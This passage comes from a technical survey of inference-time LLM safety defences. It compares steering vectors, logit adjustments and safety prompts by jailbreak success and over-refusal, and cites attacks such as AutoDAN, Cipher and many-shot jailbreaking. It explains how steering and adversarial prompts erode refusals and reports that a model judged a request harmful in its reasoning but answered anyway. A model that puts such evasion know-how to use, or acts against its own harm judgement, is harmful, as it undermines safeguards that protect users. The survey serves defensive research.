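The protection for justified refusals made little difference, since the same methods without it gave similar results. In Goyal and Daumé's explanation, an adversarial prompt disguises a harmful request well enough to move its hidden state close to those of harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer those also makes it more willing to answer the disguised request. The protection would miss such requests because it relies on examples of plain harmful requests, whose hidden states lie elsewhere. The evidence they give is a plot of the two main directions of variation in one layer, which leaves out most of the space, but the explanation fits the results.

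Xiong and colleagues are more hopeful about mixing harmful prompts into the data used to build the vector. In a preliminary study, this made their compliance vector less damaging under adversarial attacks as well. But the original vector had raised attack success to 95%, so improving on it doesn't show that the new vector is safe.

### Learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci, who also worked on the nine-behaviour study, later proposed a stronger repair in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026). Their method, CAST (constrained ablation for safe steering), also removes one direction from the steering vector, but it learns that direction by optimisation instead of using the refusal direction.

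The two-dimensional example shows why the choice of direction matters. Suppose that refusal actually depends on $u = (0.8, -0.6)$, and that $\hat r = (1, 0)$ was only an approximation. The shift towards refusal is then the dot product with $u$:

| Vector | Numbers | Intended effect | Shift towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (−3, 4) | 4 | −4.8 |
| $\hat r$ removed | (0, 4) | 4 | −2.4 |
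| $u$ removed | (0.84, 1.12) | 1.12 | 0 |
| $u$ removed, original length restored | (3, 4) | 4 | 0 |

Removing $\hat r$ leaves half of the damage. Removing $u$ eliminates it but also takes away most of the intended effect, which returns when the vector is stretched back to its original length of 5. CAST includes this last step:

$$v^* = \lVert v \rVert\,\frac{v - (v \cdot u)\,u}{\lVert v - (v \cdot u)\,u \rVert}.$$

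In a real model nobody knows $u$, and a direction that restores refusals might also ruin the intended behaviour or make the model refuse everything. Li and Kasneci therefore search for the $u$ that solves

$$\min_u L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon_e, \quad L_{\text{refusal}} \le \varepsilon_f.$$

The safety loss compares the steered model with the unsteered one on harmful requests, many of them in adversarial templates. It looks only at a short list $R$ of tokens that are typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot", over the first four tokens of the reply:

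$$D_R = \sum_{t \in R} P(t)\,\big(\log P(t) - \log P'(t)\big),$$

where $P$ is the unsteered distribution and $P'$ the steered one. If steering lowers the probability of "sorry" from 90% to 50%, that token adds 0.53 to the loss. If steering raises it to 95%, the token adds −0.05, so the optimiser gains a little by making refusals even more likely than before.

The effect loss is the full KL divergence from the model with the original vector, on prompts that bring out the intended behaviour. The refusal loss penalises extra refusals on harmless prompts, with a tolerance $\varepsilon_f$ of zero. The optimiser adds both constraints to the safety loss, increasing each constraint's weight while it is violated and lowering it otherwise. The model's own weights don't change. Finding $u$ takes about 90 minutes on one data-centre GPU for a 7B model.

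The experiments cover vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, which Li and Kasneci chose because they steer reliably. These are the attack success rates in percent at strength 1, averaged over the three behaviours and seven kinds of prompt, with the worst single case in brackets:

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | CAST |
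|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 24.5 (43.5) | 35.0 (63.5) | 33.6 (61.4) | 15.7 (29.5) |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 9.0 (20.6) | 26.8 (59.5) | 18.8 (35.9) | 7.5 (20.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5 (4.7) | 12.5 (51.2) | 10.8 (51.4) | 2.3 (8.3) |

CAST brought attack success back to about the unsteered level or below. It also worked against three kinds of attack that were not used in the optimisation. The intended behaviour mostly survived, at 105% of the original effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5-14B. Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts hardly changed. On XSTest, refusals rose by at most about 4 points from the level with the original vector and stayed within 3.2 points of the unsteered model.

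Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector can be separated from the useful part, though their tests suggest that this takes care. When they dropped both constraints for the corrigibility vector in Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points and the intended effect reversed. Removing two directions instead of one from the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-7B made the model slightly safer but cut the intended effect by more than half.

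The harmful direction also differs between behaviours, with cosine similarities from 0.24 to 0.84. An average of the three learned directions undid only about half of the damage from a sycophancy vector, so each new vector needs its own optimisation. Linear shifts also don't fully explain the changes in attack success. With CAST, steering Qwen2.5-7B either towards or away from a behaviour usually lowered attack success, whereas a linear shift would lower it in one direction and raise it in the other.

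### What should carry over to logit adjustments

None of these papers tests a logit adjustment, but the part of the finding about the first few words is the most likely to apply to one. Xiong and colleagues compared the next-token distributions of steered and unsteered models at each position of a reply. The KL divergence was largest over the first few tokens, where a model either refuses or starts to answer. A logit adjustment can directly change which of these it does.

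Suppose a developer adds 3 to the logit of the opening brace to encourage JSON. If a plain harmful request gives the brace a probability of 1% and a refusal the other 99%, the brace rises to 17%, and greedy decoding still refuses. If an adversarial prompt has already raised the brace to 20%, the same adjustment takes it to 83%, and greedy decoding outputs the brace instead of refusing. Logit adjustments should therefore also weaken safety more under adversarial prompts than on plain requests. Self-CD would be an obvious method to test this on, because it deliberately pushes the model away from refusal.

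Methods that calculate their adjustments from hidden states, using a margin or a gate, may also misclassify a disguised request if its hidden states resemble those of a harmless one. This may partly explain why RDS, which re-ranks tokens by a score based on hidden states, did so badly under jailbreaks.

Another part of the damage should not carry over to a logit adjustment. An edit in the middle layers can change how the model represents the request itself, and Xiong and colleagues found that their vectors moved the representations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. A logit adjustment leaves the prompt's hidden states and the cache unchanged, so the model keeps its original representation of the request and may return to refusing later in the reply. Consistent with this, Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors did far less harm in late layers than in middle ones,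 but they compared layers using a single harmful request. Late edits can still do harm, as the late-layer results for SCANS showed.

The repair might also work for logit adjustments. CAST measures its losses on output probabilities, so a developer could use the same losses to tune a table of adjustments. Setting the entries for refusal words to zero would not be enough, because raising the logits of other openings still makes refusals less probable. A first experiment could apply the politeness scores of An and colleagues to an instruction-tuned model and compare its attack success rate under adversarial prompts with and without the scores.

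## Safety prompts and steering vectors compared

A safety prompt changes a model's hidden states, just as a steering vector does. The developer chooses the direction and strength of the change when using a vector, whereas the model's attention computation determines both when using a prompt, and they can differ at every token.

### What a prompt does to hidden states

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measure this change by letting a model write a reply with a prompt in place and then running the model on the same reply without the prompt. The prompt's effect on token $i$ at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the two hidden states:

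$$\Delta_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)}(\text{with prompt}) - h_i^{(\ell)}(\text{without prompt}).$$

ROSE and Self-CD take the same kind of difference, but between logits instead of hidden states. When $\Delta_i$ is taken at the normalised final state, multiplying it by $W_U$ gives exactly the logits with the prompt minus those without it. In this sense, a prompt is a logit adjustment that the model recalculates at every token.

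Adding one constant vector would reproduce the prompt's effect only if every $\Delta_i$ had the same direction and the same length. The lengths turn out to vary a lot. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a prompt asking for sycophancy changed the hidden states of some tokens strongly and those of others hardly at all, and Heyman and Vandeputte saw the same with other traits and models. They therefore keep a single direction $v$ but calculate its strength from each hidden state:

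$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w^\top h + b)\,v.$$

The score $w^\top h + b$ has the same form as a margin, but training makes it high where the prompt had a large effect. If three tokens score 2, 0.1 and −1, then at $\alpha = 1$ their hidden states are shifted by $2v$, $0.1v$ and nothing. The main training method adjusts $v$, $w$ and $b$ until the hidden states match those under the prompt. It uses only replies in which the prompt worked, so steering can outperform the prompt.

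The match was measured as the remaining error divided by the size of the prompt's own effect, so a model without steering scores 1. In a test on sycophancy, from layer 10 onwards, the imitation at all layers was closer to the prompt than were other prompts that asked for the same trait in different words. A constant vector at a single layer scored above 1 at that layer, which is worse than no steering, but the error fell back below 1 in later layers.

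These measurements concern personality traits, not refusals. If a safety prompt likewise moves the model some way towards refusing many requests, the model will refuse harmless requests that it was already close to refusing. That would explain why Shi and colleagues found more over-refusal with a safety prompt than without one.

### How the effect reaches later tokens

A prompt affects later tokens through the cache, and an edit to an existing token can sometimes do the same. Zhu and Zhu construct an edit that matches, within one attention head, the effect of an added prompt token on one particular later token. The match may not hold for the next token, but it stays exact if that token's query vector, which determines what it attends to, differs from the first token's only in directions that don't affect the relevant attention scores. In a head with 128-dimensional queries, one prompt token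 rules out at most two of the dimensions in which the queries can differ. Each further prompt token can rule out one more, so a prompt of 127 tokens could rule out all of them.

Outside the permitted directions, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance. Measurements of the models' attention agreed with this, and the match generally worsened as the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens increased. A single vector may therefore imitate a short instruction better than a long safety policy.

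Brief steering can also affect an answer that comes after a stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu steered models towards a format for the final answer, stopped steering after a short span, and let the models reason before answering. The final answer still used the format, because the cache and the text written in between carried the effect forward.

### Concepts, traits and formats

Prompting scored well above steering on AxBench, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025. Its subsets for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B each contain 500 concepts that a reply should express. A judge model rates the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance from 0 to 2, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three. One low rating lowers the score sharply; for example, ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 give a score of 1. Heyman and Vandeputte report that prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075 on the two models, while ReFT-r1,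 a vector trained for the task, scored 0.509 and 0.630. They report much lower scores for a difference of means.

The imitation method changed this ranking. The table below also shows how strongly three models expressed evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the personas, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted each steering strength until the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text.

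| Method | AxBench, Gemma-2-2B | AxBench, Gemma-2-9B | Personas, Llama-3.2-3B | Personas, Llama-3.1-8B | Personas, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Imitation, constant strength, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Imitation, varying strength, one layer | 0.367 | 0.900 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Imitation, constant strength, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
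| Imitation, varying strength, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The all-layer imitation with varying strength beat the prompt in every column, mostly by small margins. Steering at all layers mattered more than varying the strength, since constant vectors at all layers came close to the best results or exceeded them. In Gemma-2-2B, the gain on AxBench also came with noticeably less relevant answers. The persona tests may put prompts at a disadvantage, because safety training discourages a model from playing an evil character but encourages the behaviour that a safety prompt asks for.

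Prompts did better in three of four models on IFEval, which checks formatting instructions with a program. Phi-3-mini followed 72.5% of the instructions with the prompt and 69.0% with the all-layer imitation. The corresponding figures were 66.8% and 68.7% for Gemma-2-2B, 61.8% and 61.1% for Mistral-7B, and 85.7% and 71.9% for Gemma-2-9B. This version of the imitation learned to reproduce the prompted replies rather than the hidden states, which worked better on these tasks. Five of the twelve instruction types include a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector per type can't convey. Without those five, the imitation beat the prompt in three of the four models. A safety policy with exceptions for medical or legal questions also contains such details.

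Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that the winner depends on the behaviour. They tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, using a difference of means at layer 15 and a one-sentence prompt beginning "You are". GPT-4.1 rated how clearly the replies showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100:

| Type of behaviour | Steering vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
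| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Their explanation is that a vector can amplify a general disposition but can't supply facts about someone's life. Results on formatting were mixed: the vectors controlled double spacing well but did worse than the prompt on capital letters. Refusal looks more like a disposition than a fact, which would favour vectors, but a refusal is only useful if the model also recognises what is harmful.

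The vector's narrow wins matter less once the quality of the replies is considered. Averaged over all trials, steered replies scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted replies scored about 80 and 88. The steered averages may include strengths well above the best one, since Bas and Novak tried values from 1 to 20. Even so, a lead of 2 or 3 points on a trait means little if the reply no longer answers the question. Bas and Novak also couldn't predict which behaviours steering would work on. Across the 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples had a correlation of only −0.05 with steering success, whereas Braun had found that greater separation along the vector made steering more reliable.

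### BarrierSteer and the Self-Reminder prompt

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compares a safety prompt with several kinds of hidden-state steering on the same attacks. The prompt, Self-Reminder, has about 40 words, split between the system message and the start of the user's request.

Their own method, BarrierSteer, trains four small neural networks to score hidden states at layer 20, where a negative score means unsafe. It merges the scores into one value $B(h)$, which lies close to the lowest of the four, and intervenes only when $B$ is negative. Let $g$ be the gradient of $B$ at the current hidden state and $u = h_t - h_{t-1}$ the step from the previous token's state. With one merged score, the correction simplifies to

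$$h_t' = h_t + \frac{\max\big(0,\; -\alpha B(h_t) - g^\top u\big)}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\; g.$$

For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number that equals its score, and it falls from −1 to −2 between two tokens. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the correction is $0.2 + 1 = 1.2$, which brings the score to −0.8. This reverses the fall and moves the state slightly closer to the boundary than it was before the fall.

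Tran and colleagues tested nine attacks from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and jailbreaks. They also tested an adaptive attack, which they optimised against the defended models. The plain vector in the table is a difference-of-means vector applied at strength 1. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Defence | Attack success, nine attacks | Attack success, adaptive | Harmless refused, XSTest | GSM8K accuracy |
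|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 19.5 | 70.0 | 28.0 | 74.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Self-Reminder | 12.9 | 66.0 | 38.8 | 72.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Plain vector | 19.0 | 62.0 | 31.2 | 73.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | BarrierSteer | 0.0 | 53.0 | 32.0 | 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | None | 51.2 | 74.0 | 20.4 | 64.2 |
| Ministral-8B | Self-Reminder | 20.3 | 74.0 | 22.0 | 67.6 |
| Ministral-8B | Plain vector | 51.3 | 78.0 | 17.2 | 65.1 |
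| Ministral-8B | BarrierSteer | 0.8 | 19.6 | 21.0 | 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 6.1 | 72.0 | 41.6 | 20.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Self-Reminder | 3.2 | 2.0 | 68.0 | 9.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Plain vector | 6.5 | 70.0 | 41.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | BarrierSteer | 1.3 | 1.6 | 43.4 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | None | 23.9 | 62.0 | 27.6 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Self-Reminder | 9.1 | 40.0 | 36.4 | 31.0 |
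| Qwen2-1.5B | Plain vector | 19.1 | 58.0 | 32.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | BarrierSteer | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 13.0 |

The prompt defended against the nine attacks better than the plain vector in every model. The vector had a visible effect only in Qwen. The prompt also caused more over-refusal in every model. The increase was largest in Llama 2, where mathematics accuracy also fell by half.

Self-Reminder worked best against attacks that add optimised strings of tokens to a request. It cut the success rate of one such attack, AutoPrompt, from 62.5% to 12.5% in Ministral. But it failed against AutoDAN, which produces readable jailbreak prompts, and slightly raised that attack's success rate in Gemma, Ministral and Qwen. Readable jailbreaks contain their own instructions, which may counteract the reminder more effectively than strings of odd tokens do.

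BarrierSteer nearly eliminated the nine attacks, but it was trained on the same nine attacks, applied to different harmful requests. The adaptive attack is a more informative test because it was not in the training data. Against it, BarrierSteer clearly beat the prompt in Ministral and Qwen and tied with it in Llama 2. Its lead in Gemma is uncertain because the result had a standard deviation of 23 points across runs.

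BarrierSteer's advantage over the prompt depends partly on choosing the steering strength, $\alpha$, separately for each model. Tran and colleagues say the results use $\alpha = 0.01$, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama 2 match those they list elsewhere for $\alpha = 0.1$. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73.0% of the time against Gemma and 18.7% against Llama 2, both higher than with the prompt. Using 0.1 for every model would make Qwen refuse 60% of the harmless questions.

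Qwen also lost about half of its mathematics accuracy under BarrierSteer, although the paper describes the method as preserving usefulness. The loss was just as large at a tenth of the strength, and the plain vector caused a similar loss. This suggests that something in the shared set-up for editing hidden states caused the loss, not the safety correction itself.

Linear scores did fairly well. In a separate test on Qwen with 14 categories of harm, BarrierSteer reduced harmful replies from 22.8% to 0.9% with neural networks and to 2.9% with linear classifiers. Attack success remained much higher when the same score only decided when to add a fixed vector than with BarrierSteer's own correction.

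### Decoding-based and hidden-state defences side by side

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares logit-based and hidden-state defences under matched conditions. The comparison doesn't include a safety prompt, but ROSE and Self-CD both derive their logit adjustments from one.

TERM itself uses no safety direction. It measures how evenly one layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens, and compares this with the value at the end of the prompt. If attention stays more spread out than it was there, a signal $C_t$ between 0 and 1 builds up. The method then rescales what the layer adds to the hidden states of the most recent tokens:

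$$h_{\text{out}}' = h_{\text{in}} + \omega_t\,(h_{\text{out}} - h_{\text{in}}), \qquad \omega_t = \max(-1,\; 1 - \beta C_t).$$

At $\beta = 9$, the reference setting for Llama 3.1 8B, the layer's contribution vanishes when $C_t$ reaches 0.11 and fully reverses at 0.22.

The other five methods use steering directions. Jailbreak Antidote changes only some entries of the hidden state. Surgical removes a direction linked to mistaken refusals. InferAligner takes its vectors from a separate aligned model and applies them through a gate. Conditional steering adds a vector only if the request resembles a stored pattern. (Its usual abbreviation is CAST, like that of Li and Kasneci's unrelated method.) AdaSteer sets the strength of two vectors, for refusal and compliance, separately for each request. The table gives average attack success over seven jailbreaks and average over-refusal on XSTest and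 OKTest, in percent:

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks | Llama 3.1 8B: over-refusal | Qwen2.5-7B: attacks | Qwen2.5-7B: over-refusal | Gemma-2-9B: attacks | Gemma-2-9B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 5.6 | 58.6 | 5.0 | 69.7 | 13.7 |
| ROSE | 20.1 | 9.5 | 55.0 | 3.0 | 49.1 | 18.3 |
| Self-CD | 45.0 | 6.3 | 62.4 | 4.0 | 68.4 | 14.8 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 23.4 | 8.6 | 30.4 | 6.8 | 58.4 | 16.7 |
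| Surgical | 24.3 | 17.6 | 60.0 | 4.8 | 21.0 | 9.4 |
| InferAligner | 28.1 | 19.5 | 34.1 | 6.6 | 29.3 | 25.6 |
| Conditional steering | 36.6 | 5.0 | 58.0 | 4.4 | 65.9 | 18.1 |
| AdaSteer | 8.1 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 14.1 | 7.2 |
| TERM | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 10.7 | 6.8 |

The two best methods edit hidden states and adapt the strength of the edit to the input. ROSE ranked third on Llama but had little effect on Qwen. Self-CD is a poor test of logit-based defences because it is designed to reduce refusals.

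On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares ordinary answers with those of the undefended model, ROSE and Self-CD won only 1% to 3% of comparisons. The five steering baselines won 38% to 50%, where 50% would mean equal quality. The 1% to 3% win rates are hard to reconcile with Zhong and colleagues' finding that ROSE improved AlpacaEval scores in two older models. They also seem inconsistent with the low over-refusal rates, since a response must be substantive to avoid counting as a refusal. Very short answers or an implementation problem could explain both results.

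TERM's lead over AdaSteer depends partly on one attack, Cipher, in which the attacker requests an encoded reply. The undefended Llama blocked none of these requests. A version of TERM without one component blocked 99% of them, although it did worse than no defence on four of the other six attacks. Some of the replies counted as blocked may simply have been unreadable. Without Cipher, the two methods block almost the same share of attacks in Gemma (87.5% and 87.7%), while TERM keeps a lead of about 3 percentage points in Llama and 6 in Qwen.

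TERM added little to models that were already well defended. Qwen3.5-9B blocked 94.6% of attacks without it and 95.6% with it. Averages can also obscure losses on individual prompts. In Qwen3-14B, TERM blocked 15.9% of attack prompts that had previously succeeded but let through 8.6% that the model had previously blocked. It also introduced refusals for 6.0% of harmless prompts and removed them for 1.6%.

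### Conditions for a fair comparison

Some of these results would change if the methods were tuned equally. BarrierSteer learned from about 2.75 million labelled hidden states per model, while Self-Reminder used its standard wording. The plain vector was also at a disadvantage, because Tran and colleagues tried only one strength and one layer. Wording matters as much for prompts as strength does for vectors. In the RDS experiments, one safety prompt caused far more over-refusal in Llama 3 than another. Researchers should therefore try several wordings as well as several strengths, and choose between them using requests outside the final test.

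A fair comparison also holds over-refusal equal, which the published results for Qwen2-1.5B roughly allow. With Self-Reminder, the model refused 36.4% of harmless questions. With BarrierSteer, it refused 29.4% at $\alpha = 0.01$, where adaptive attacks succeeded 24.8% of the time, and 60.1% at $\alpha = 0.1$, where they succeeded 12.7% of the time. Interpolating to a refusal rate of 36.4% gives an attack success rate of about 22%, compared with 40% for the prompt, so BarrierSteer still does better on this model. Researchers could adjust the prompt's strength too, by scaling its logit contrast.

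Researchers comparing defences need to optimise the attacks again for each defence rather than reuse the same prompts, because an attack optimised against the undefended model may fail against any defence that changes the model's behaviour. They should also include attacks that none of the defences were trained on.

Computational overhead is easier to equalise. A model processes a safety prompt once, after which every new token attends to a few dozen extra positions. BarrierSteer increased generation time by 12% in a test on Qwen2-1.5B, and TERM reduced Llama's speed by about 6%. ROSE and Self-CD, which need a second forward pass, were slower than TERM. Training also counts, because a new model needs new vectors or classifiers but can often use an old prompt.

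### Where the evidence on logit adjustments is thin

Most of these comparisons between prompts and vectors test edits to hidden states in the middle of the model, so their results may not carry over to logit adjustments. Dang and colleagues moved TERM's intervention to the last of Llama's 32 layers, where it can act only through the logits. Attack success stayed at 4% or below, but the model failed to give a substantive answer to 96% to 99% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 1.2% when the intervention was at layer 12. Reversing a layer's contribution that late probably damages the text, and a gentler logit adjustment might avoid this problem.

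Direct comparisons of logit-based methods with prompts give mixed results. RDS outperformed a safety prompt on some plain requests but did worse than one under jailbreaks. SWAI outperformed a prompt in a base model. ROSE improves on a safety prompt but includes that prompt in its own method.

There is the least evidence on how a safety prompt compares with a logit adjustment calculated from a safety vector or margin, as in SASA. Ko and colleagues came closest to testing this when they compared SASA with self-debiasing, a prompt-based method, but they measured toxicity, so their results can't be compared with Self-Reminder's attack success rates.

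## Using a safety prompt and a steering vector together

If a safety prompt and a steering vector each make safe replies more likely, using both should help more than using either alone, but it is hard to guess how much more. The vector might only repeat what the prompt already does, or it might work better because the prompt is there. Comparing percentages of safe replies can suggest either conclusion, depending on how safe the model was to begin with.

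### A rule for the combined effect

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2026) proposes that the effects of prompting and steering add on the log-odds scale. In Bayesian statistics, the log-odds of a hypothesis after some evidence equal its prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence. In this account, the hypothesis is that a certain behaviour, such as answering like a psychopath, is the right one in the current context. Examples of the behaviour in the prompt supply evidence for the hypothesis, and a steering vector shifts its prior.

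Earlier studies of long prompts found that each further example has less effect. Instead of letting the evidence grow in proportion to the number of examples $N$, Bigelow and colleagues therefore let it grow as $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

For the vector, they assume that the log-odds of the behaviour are a linear function of the hidden state, $w^\top h + \beta$, which has the same form as a margin. Adding $m$ times the vector $v$ changes this by $m\,w^\top v$, whatever $h$ is. With $a = w^\top v$, the full rule is

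$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the behaviour and $b$ its log-odds without examples or steering. No term contains both $m$ and $N$, so the vector contributes the same amount however many examples the prompt contains.

The rule also gives the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b + a\,m}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

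Suppose $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the behaviour reaches even odds after 16 examples. A vector that subtracts 2 from the log-odds raises this number to 36, and one that adds 2 lowers it to 4. The rule is relevant to many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of a model answering harmful requests. If the rule holds, an attacker needs more examples when a safety vector is used, but enough of them will still succeed.

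Calling the vector's effect a change of prior is partly an interpretation. The equation adds the prior and the evidence together, so it would look the same if the vector added evidence instead. Bigelow and colleagues prefer "prior" because the shift is the same for every input.

### How well the rule fits

The main experiment used Bigelow and colleagues' five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, which ask whether the model would say a given statement. The sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning. "Yes" matches the persona in half of the questions, so a general preference for "yes" would not help. Each prompt contained 0 to 128 earlier questions, all answered in character. The researchers added a difference-of-means vector at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded the probability of the matching answer, averaged over 100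 random prompts for each combination of prompt length and vector strength.

For each set of questions, they fitted the four numbers $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to 725 of these averages, from 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. To test the rule, they left out about three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the results from the rest. The correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for $N^*$. The correlation for probabilities was also 0.98 in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. It was 0.96 on a task in which the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels.

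A correlation this high shows that the rule gets the overall shape right. It is weaker evidence that the effects add exactly, because many of the 725 averages lie on a long plateau near 100%, where almost any S-shaped curve would fit, and because the data included strengths close to each missing one. A stricter test would add an interaction term between $m$ and $N$ and check whether it improves the predictions. Bigelow and colleagues do not report doing this.

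The fit was weakest, at 0.87, for traits the model already tends to show, such as openness. These traits are the closest match in the experiments to safe behaviour in an aligned model. Part of the drop may be statistical, since correlations tend to be lower when the values vary less.

The rule also fails for strong vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B it held for strengths between about −3 and 3, or −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilism sets. Beyond that, the probability of the matching answer drifted towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. A safety vector that is too strong could therefore cancel the effect of a good prompt. In phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

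The prompts in these experiments all contained examples of a behaviour rather than safety instructions. Applying the rule to a safety prompt requires assuming that an instruction also shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount.

### The same rule from three starting points

Suppose a safety prompt and a steering vector each add 2 to the log-odds of a safe reply:

| Log-odds at the start | Neither | One of them | Both | Gain from the first | Gain from the second |
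|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 10 points | 38 points |
| −2 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 38 points | 38 points |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 98% | 38 points | 10 points |

The same rule applies in every row, but the combined effect looks different depending on the starting point. From −4, the second intervention seems to gain much more than the first, which looks like synergy. From −2 the two look additive, and from 0 the second looks mostly redundant. Any intervention gains little when outputs are already mostly safe, so a model that starts at 98% safe would gain less than 2 points from both together.

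Whether two interventions really reinforce each other depends on the interaction in log-odds. Writing $L$ for the log-odds of a safe reply in each condition, this is

$$I = L_{\text{both}} - L_{\text{prompt}} - L_{\text{vector}} + L_{\text{neither}}.$$

The interaction between the prompt and the vector is zero in all three rows. A positive value would mean synergy, and a negative value would mean redundancy. Calculating it requires results from all four conditions (neither, prompt only, vector only, and both), and many papers leave one out.

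SafeInfer is one case with results for all four conditions (neither method, each alone, and both), though it uses a contrast with a harmful copy of the model instead of a safety prompt. In Llama 2, the vector cut attack success by 9.2 percentage points on its own and by only 1.2 when added to the contrast. In log-odds, the reductions were 0.50 and 0.34, so most of the apparent redundancy comes from measuring in percentage points.

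Log-odds can also mislead when a benchmark mixes easy and hard requests. Suppose half of the requests start at log-odds of 0 and the other half, which contain a strong jailbreak, start at −6. If the prompt and the vector each add exactly 2 for every request, the overall share of safe replies rises from 25% to 45% with one intervention and to 55% with both. The log-odds of that overall share rise by 0.89 with the first intervention but only 0.41 with the second. A negative interaction in pooled results is therefore weak evidence that the prompt and the vector are redundant, unless the requests are similar or the analysis treats each one separately.

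### Self-Guard: amplifying the prompt's own effect

*Self-Guard* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines a safety prompt with a vector that comes from the prompt itself. The experiments use Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters in "thinking" mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. With a safety prompt, the model nearly always wrote in its reasoning that a harmful request was harmful, but it sometimes answered anyway. In the paper's example, a user wants a blog post recommending an essential oil as a treatment for schizophrenia. The prompted model writes in its reasoning that it should not spread misleading information, and then writes the endorsement.

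The prompt is a version of Self-Reminder that tells the model not to write harmful or misleading content. The vector $v$ is the difference of means between 1,000 harmful requests with this prompt and the same requests without it. Self-Guard adds it while the prompt is in place:

$$h' = h_{\text{with prompt}} + \lambda v.$$

For an average harmful request, the prompt has already moved the hidden state by $v$, so adding $\lambda v$ brings the total shift to $(1+\lambda)v$. Self-Guard therefore exaggerates the prompt's average effect, much as contrasting logits with and without the prompt does at strengths above 1. Zheng and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.5$ at layer 20 for the 8B model, and $\lambda = 0.3$ at three consecutive layers for the other two models, where the additions probably accumulate.

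The prompt alone is a baseline. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, which here consists of plain harmful requests, and on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks. The last two columns give the changes in log-odds.

| Model | Test | No defence | Prompt | Prompt and vector | Change from prompt | Further change from vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | HarmBench | 40.8% | 12.0% | 4.8% | −1.6 | −1.0 |
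| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | 35.5% | 10.5% | 5.0% | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | HarmBench | 38.0% | 6.8% | 3.0% | −2.1 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | WildJailbreak | 44.3% | 16.9% | 12.9% | −1.4 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | WildJailbreak | 40.3% | 10.4% | 8.0% | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | WildJailbreak | 33.1% | 6.3% | 4.8% | −2.0 | −0.3 |

The prompt accounts for most of the reduction in harmful answers in every row. For the 14B model on HarmBench, the prompt lowers the rate of harmful answers by 31.2 percentage points and the vector lowers it by 3.8. The vector's contribution is relatively larger in log-odds, at 0.9 against the prompt's 2.1, which means the vector more than halves the odds of a harmful answer.

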